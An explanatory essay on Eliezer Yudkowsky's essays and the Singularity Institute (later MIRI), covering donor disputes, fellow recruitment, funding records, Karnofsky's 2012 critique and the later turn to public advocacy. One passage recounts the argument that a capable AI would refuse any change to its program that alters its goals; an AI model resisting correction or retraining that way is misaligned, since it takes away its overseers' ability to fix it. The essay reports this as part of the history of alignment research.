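Yudkowsky gave mormon2 himself no explanation. He replied that spending a year on a book was hardly the same as watching an episode of anime. He said the question would be fair under other circumstances, but he did not care to justify himself there. He offered to answer elsewhere if mormon2 had donated. He also objected that the post did not belong on LessWrong, which was "about human rationality, not the Singularity Institute, and not me". A reader replied that Yudkowsky had been using the site as a soapbox and that the institute advertised there. Yudkowsky pointed out that the site also carried notices for its other sponsor, the Future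 of Humanity Institute.

mormon2 was hostile throughout and later described the whole post as a social experiment, which gave people a reason to ignore him. Kaj, a donor who had given about $1,500, thought the question deserved an answer whoever had asked it. He had reconsidered his support several times because the institute did not seem to be accomplishing much. He had recently become less worried, but credited this to people there other than Yudkowsky. If he were a newcomer, he wrote, a refusal to explain how the money helped would have been the biggest warning sign he could imagine. Someone from the institute apologized to him and promised a page on its work within a week. Kaj found most of the answers in the thread adequate, but he had to get them largely from other commenters.

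Readers objected that Yudkowsky published too little about his timeless decision theory, an account of how an agent should choose when others can predict its decision. One reader, mormon2, asked why someone committed to Friendly AI had not published the mathematics. Around the same time, another reader told Yudkowsky, in a comment on Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, that real artists ship and that he hadn't. The reader added that any advance Yudkowsky kept in his head might as well not exist.

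Yudkowsky answered that he had explained his decision theory well enough for Wei Dai, a regular contributor, and some others to understand it. He said a philosophically competent person who had read the right books could reconstruct the rest from a post listing its ingredients. This shows that there was a theory and that a few people could follow it, but it's a weak defense for someone whose stated problem was a shortage of researchers. A full write-up would have been an obvious way to attract people in decision theory who did not read LessWrong.

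### What he still planned in 2011

Yudkowsky still intended to build the AI. In the 2011 interview he said he would finish the book, which he was thinking of calling *The Art of Rationality*, and then spend at least a year studying mathematics. After that he meant to "never look back" and work on decision theory for self-modifying systems. Once he had finished the theory, he would implement it and run the AI.

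He intended to return to the problem of how an AI could rewrite itself and be sure of keeping its goals. He made the informal argument with a story about Gandhi. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and knows that he would kill if he took it. By the same reasoning, a capable AI should refuse any change to its program that would alter its goals.

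Yudkowsky could not turn this into a proof. The standard mathematics of decision-making broke down when a system had to reason about changing the part of itself that did the reasoning. Another obstacle was Löb's theorem, a result in logic about formal systems strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove that a statement is true provided the system can prove it, then the system can prove the statement itself. A system that trusted all its proofs in this way could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. But an AI that could not trust its own proofs would seem to have no good reason to trust a successor that reasoned as it did. In 2011 he did not know how to design a self-modifying AI that avoided this problem.

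## What surveys, donor records and critics show about the results

The most direct evidence that Yudkowsky's writing brought people to the Singularity Institute (SIAI) comes from the institute itself. In a list of its 2009 accomplishments, quoted in Timelines, it called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many participants in its Visiting Fellows program had first discovered the organization through the site. It did not say how many, and it depended on donations, so it had a reason to present its website as a success.

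The program brought people to live and work alongside the staff. Anna Salamon wrote in December 2009 that "15 Less Wrongers" had spent the summer in a big house in Santa Clara. Later fellows could write papers on AI risk, study decision theory or improve the LessWrong wiki, and the institute covered their room, board and, if they needed it, airfare. LessWrong had opened only that February, so the summer's fellows probably already knew Yudkowsky's essays from Overcoming Bias.

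One of them, a software developer from Sweden, gave up five weeks of vacation to work on papers and the Singularity Summit website. That winter he came back to look for a programming job in the Bay Area, partly so he could donate. His biggest regret was that he had "kept lurking for so long" before getting in touch.

Yudkowsky's forbidding 2003 recruiting page had discouraged others from applying. Several commenters under Salamon's call said the page had made them think the institute had no use for them, and one had applied that same day. Salamon instead told readers to let the institute be the one to say no. Within days, 19 people had emailed her. Yudkowsky conceded that she and the people around Michael Vassar, the institute's president, could work with a much wider range of people than he could. The institute had changed its recruiters at about the time it gained a large readership, so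 the essays alone can't explain how it attracted the fellows.

The program did produce some research. Peter de Blanc wrote a paper on expected utility as a visiting fellow and was a research fellow by early 2011. But a researcher close to the institute later admitted that the institute had overestimated how easily skilled people would make progress on papers this way. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* of August 2011 called the rationality community "a critical source of funding and talent". In the same plan, the institute hoped that Yudkowsky's books would reach new audiences that "may contain the technical researchers we need", so it was still looking for them two years after the daily posts ended.

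### Whether the money followed the essays

Yudkowsky said in his 2011 interview that the institute had been "growing at a better clip" since he started explaining the basics. Outsiders can check only the growth in donations. Brandon Reinhart reviewed the institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009 in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) and found that donations had risen markedly from 2006 because of new large donors. In 2007, Peter Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000.

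The timing of the institute's fundraising is awkward for Yudkowsky. Thiel's matching drive ended in February 2006, nine months before Overcoming Bias opened and about a year and a half before the daily posts began. The institute spent more than it took in only in 2008, when Yudkowsky was posting every day, although Reinhart thought it was just using up a surplus from 2007. Reinhart had expected to find a broad base of small donors, but wrote that he must have been mistaken.

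Later figures support the claim better. In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed the institute's staff and published his notes. The staff told him that the institute had brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. By those figures, Thiel provided between 36% and 50% of the total, and at least $250,000 came from everyone else, including people who paid to attend the Summit. People at the institute also told Reinhart that 2010 had been its best year yet for both the amount given and the number of donors.

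Some of that money came through the readership. The staff told Karnofsky that the fellows program cost about $15,000 a month and had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations". They did not show him the accounts, and one of the people he interviewed ran the program. Reinhart, for example, had never given to the institute before he read about its programs on LessWrong, and by the end of his study he had decided to give more than he had pledged.

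The essays probably helped widen the institute's support after 2009, but they did not start its growth. Tax filings can't confirm this because they record who gave but not why. Karnofsky found no public statement by Thiel agreeing with the institute's specific views on AI, and suspected Thiel might have been paying for the Summit or for ambitious technology in general.

The reasons for some much larger gifts are on record. Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, gave the institute $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its technical research. It gave $3.75 million the next year, partly because an outside machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of *Logical Induction*, a paper by five of the institute's researchers. The larger grant was therefore partly a response to mathematical research, which the institute had put first since 2013, when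 it cut back on outreach.

### What readers and effective altruists told surveys

In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, about a quarter recalled finding the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction in which Yudkowsky gave Harry a scientific education. He began publishing it in February 2010, after the Sequences were finished. According to Timelines, several of the institute's larger donors also first learned of the institute through the novel.

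Many readers found Yudkowsky's novel first and read the Sequences later or not at all, which makes it harder to credit the essays with LessWrong's growth. He later said that he could write 100,000 words of fiction with the effort of 10,000 words of nonfiction.

LessWrong also introduced people to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% said they had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. By 2020 the figure was 8.2%.

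The drop from 31% in 2014 to 8.2% means that most people were now arriving by routes other than LessWrong, though LessWrong may still have been sending as many people as before. If the movement had grown to 3.8 times its earlier size, the two percentages would represent the same number of people. Both surveys also depended on who chose to answer. People who still read LessWrong may have been more likely to see an announcement of the 2014 survey, which would have raised the 31% figure.

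Neither figure shows what would have happened without LessWrong. Suppose that 100 people first heard of effective altruism there, and that 70 of them would otherwise have heard of it from a friend or a book within a few years. LessWrong then added 30 people to the movement and gave the other 70 an earlier start, but a survey would count all 100. A survey can also undercount LessWrong's influence. Someone who heard of the movement from a friend but was persuaded only by the Sequences would be counted as having come through the friend.

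It is similarly uncertain whether the essays changed how anyone thought. One effective altruist argued that LessWrong had kept the movement's standards of reasoning high mostly by attracting people who already cared about clear thinking and passing them on. Another complained that too many people who might have organized rationality groups had left for effective altruism or AI risk, which threatened the supply of new recruits to both. Organizers leaving for AI risk did, however, serve Yudkowsky's original purpose.

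### Karnofsky's assessment of 2012

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the most thorough outside criticism of the institute in these years, Karnofsky (2012) explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend it to donors. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little in them. But he did not think they showed that Yudkowsky was unusually rational, just as enjoyable essays about basketball would not show that their writer could play.

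Karnofsky wanted evidence of success at something difficult that outsiders could recognize, such as a profitable company, a major prize or a clear innovation. He had asked the staff about this in 2011. They answered that publishing knowledge useful for building general AI might be dangerous, and that they had changed direction several times. Their example was Flare, the abandoned programming language, which they thought could have been impressive. Karnofsky replied that they could develop something harmless, such as speech recognition, which would test their abilities as well as raise money.

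He thought an unearned belief in its own rationality would harm the institute. When outsiders rejected its arguments, the institute would blame their reasoning instead of improving the arguments. It would also hire people who already shared its assumptions and put too much trust in untested theories. He believed several of these things were already happening.

Karnofsky also thought the institute's work didn't match its stated aim of building Friendly AI or supplying the theory for it. Its staff published little and seemed more occupied with LessWrong posts and rationality training, while Yudkowsky was writing popular books. If the plan was to make people more rational so that they would support the mission, he argued, then it was even more important to test whether the institute's views came from superior rationality.

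He objected more strongly to the mission itself. He put the chance that switching on an AI would end in disaster at over 90%, even if the world's best experts had checked its goals, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He preferred what he called a tool, which works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps shows a route. An agent would carry out the action itself. He thought a capable enough tool could help people solve the problem of Friendliness and make any earlier theory obsolete.

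Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director the previous November, responded two months later in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012). He conceded that people at the institute, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that its leaders had many times been "pretty irrational" about running an organization. He still thought they were more rational than most people. He said worldly success was not a good test of rationality, because success also depends on intelligence, money and the ability to work hard, and rationality alone predicts it only weakly.

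Karnofsky replied that among people as well off as the institute's supporters, rationality should predict success strongly. A defender of the institute pointed out that LessWrong readers had done better on a battery of reasoning tests than any other group he knew of. That is some evidence that the readers reasoned well, but without scores from before they found the site, it can't show that reading the essays caused this.

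Muehlhauser was more confident about the gap between goals and activities. He said a team to work on Friendly AI would need at least a few million dollars a year, and enough people who cared about AI risk that some might be exceptional mathematicians. The institute had had neither until very recently, he said, so it had concentrated on building a movement through LessWrong, the fan fiction and the Summit. He also answered that tools had hidden dangers of their own and that designing them safely would take the same experts. He added that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent.

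The institute's next steps fit his defense of movement-building fairly well. It held its first workshop on the mathematics of self-trusting systems that November and sold the Summit in December. In April 2013 it announced that it would shift effort from outreach to research. Nate Soares, then at Google, attended the sixth workshop in December 2013 and was running the institute by June 2015. But the defense covers only the years when there was no team, and it leaves Karnofsky's question about testing unanswered.

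The institute's competence was harder to defend. Two former employees stole $118,803 in 2009, 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. An intern, Amy Willey Labenz, uncovered the theft. By July 2012 the institute had won judgments for the full amount and recovered several thousand dollars.

### The charge of insularity

Karnofsky's worry about like-minded hiring was part of a broader complaint about the community, whose critics have described LessWrong's culture as inward-looking and full of private jargon. The mathematician who interviewed Yudkowsky in 2011 was friendlier, but he too was distressed that people with different visions of the future did most of their serious thinking among people who agreed with them. He thought this made each group, including environmentalists, more confident than an outsider would find reasonable.

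Newcomers who did get in gave a different account. The Swedish developer wrote that visiting fellows did not have to share the institute's beliefs, and that people there would discuss disagreements as thoroughly as anyone wanted. He had liked the place enough to return, so he is not a neutral witness. A group can also argue endlessly about details while taking the same large assumptions for granted.

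Yudkowsky accepted part of the charge in his preface to the 2015 collection of the Sequences. He had written scornfully about ideas he considered stupid because he thought ridicule could wake people up. He now took more seriously the danger of building communities that treated the views of low-status outsiders with "open mockery and contempt". He also thought his readers had so far been very good about not using his rhetoric to bully anyone.

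### Yudkowsky's own verdicts

The scorn was the fifth of five large mistakes that Yudkowsky listed in that preface. He thought the largest was teaching a theory of good thinking without realizing that the hard part was learning to practice it. The second largest was using grand, abstract problems as examples, when people learn skills more easily on problems close to their own lives. He also thought he had said too much about belief and too little about action, and had organized the material badly.

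All five concern how well he taught. In the preface he does not address whether the essays found anyone who could work on Friendly AI, which was his reason for writing them. He judged the teaching mildly favorably, saying that the posts had helped "a surprising number of people a surprising amount", though not reliably, and were better than nothing.

He credited the Center for Applied Rationality with correcting the neglect of practice. The institute had run a "minicamp" and a longer "boot camp" on rationality in 2011, and that August it planned to hand such training to a separate organization so that it could concentrate on AI. The new group's name became public in May 2012. One of Muehlhauser's reasons for starting it was that the institute's own staff needed to become more rational.

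The separation did not last. In 2015 the center ran a summer program for the institute that, according to Timelines, was relatively successful at recruiting staff. In 2018 the two organizations held eight workshops for computer scientists, which combined lessons on reasoning with material on AI risk. This was close to the plan Yudkowsky had described in 2003, except that it used workshops instead of a book.

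By 2023 Yudkowsky was judging the results by the research, and much more harshly. In an interview that spring, he said he had tried to help people start working on alignment, roughly the current name for the Friendly AI problem. Some had "got some distance", but they had not become specialists doing great work. He thought they lacked the skill of telling good research from bad, which schools don't teach and scientists mostly learn by working with other scientists. He said he might write more posts about it but did not expect them to work. He also said the fan fiction had given readers a fragment of the skill, because they had spent time with a character who had it.

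The interviewer also asked Yudkowsky whether, when he wrote the essays, he would have expected some of the world's most successful people to be rationalists by now. He answered that he would have expected it only if the project had gone about as well as the top tenth of his expectations, and it had not. He said his own study of probability had helped him "in, like, scattered bits and pieces".

Yudkowsky's standard was extremely high, since he expected AI to kill everyone and was asking whether anyone had come close to solving the problem. Nearly every recruit to the field has failed by that measure, including those who never read his work. But he had set himself that standard when he went looking for exceptional people, and by his own judgment he did not find enough of them.

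### Whether the warnings also recruited builders

The idea of an intelligence explosion makes AI sound dangerous, but also like the most powerful thing anyone could build. A reader can accept that AI would be powerful without accepting that it would be dangerous, as Yudkowsky did until 2000. Spreading the idea as a warning might therefore lead some people to try to build such an AI.

A possible case came up in 2011, when the institute's staff told Karnofsky that a "friend of the community" had been hired for Google's team on general AI and that another might follow. They offered this as a sign that outsiders took them seriously. In the same conversation, they said they would not pursue commercial inventions because they feared helping someone build an unfriendly AI first.

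This case is weak evidence because the notes don't include the person's name or whether Yudkowsky's writing had anything to do with the job, and a worried employee might have made the team more careful. Shane Legg, the future co-founder of DeepMind who argued with Yudkowsky in 2008, is not a clear example either, because he already had his own views on how to build general AI. The worry is reasonable, but these cases can't show that the warnings sped anything up.

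### The turn to the public

By 2024 the institute, now called MIRI, had shifted its emphasis from research to public communication. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As before, Yudkowsky had turned from technical work to writing when the technical work was going badly. At the end of 2020, MIRI had reported slow progress on the research it began in 2017 and said it needed to change course.

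In the Sequences he first taught readers how to think, whereas in the new book he puts the conclusion in the title. By the time of the 2023 interview, shortly after he called in *Time* for a halt to further AI training runs, he had begun to doubt that the public needed so much preparation. He had assumed that a halt had no popular support, but friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to it, more so than the people he had spent years talking to.

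In 2009 Yudkowsky needed a few exceptional readers to help him build a safe AI. The halt to AI development that he later called for depends instead on voters and governments, who do not have to be good at mathematics or to have read about biases such as scope insensitivity.
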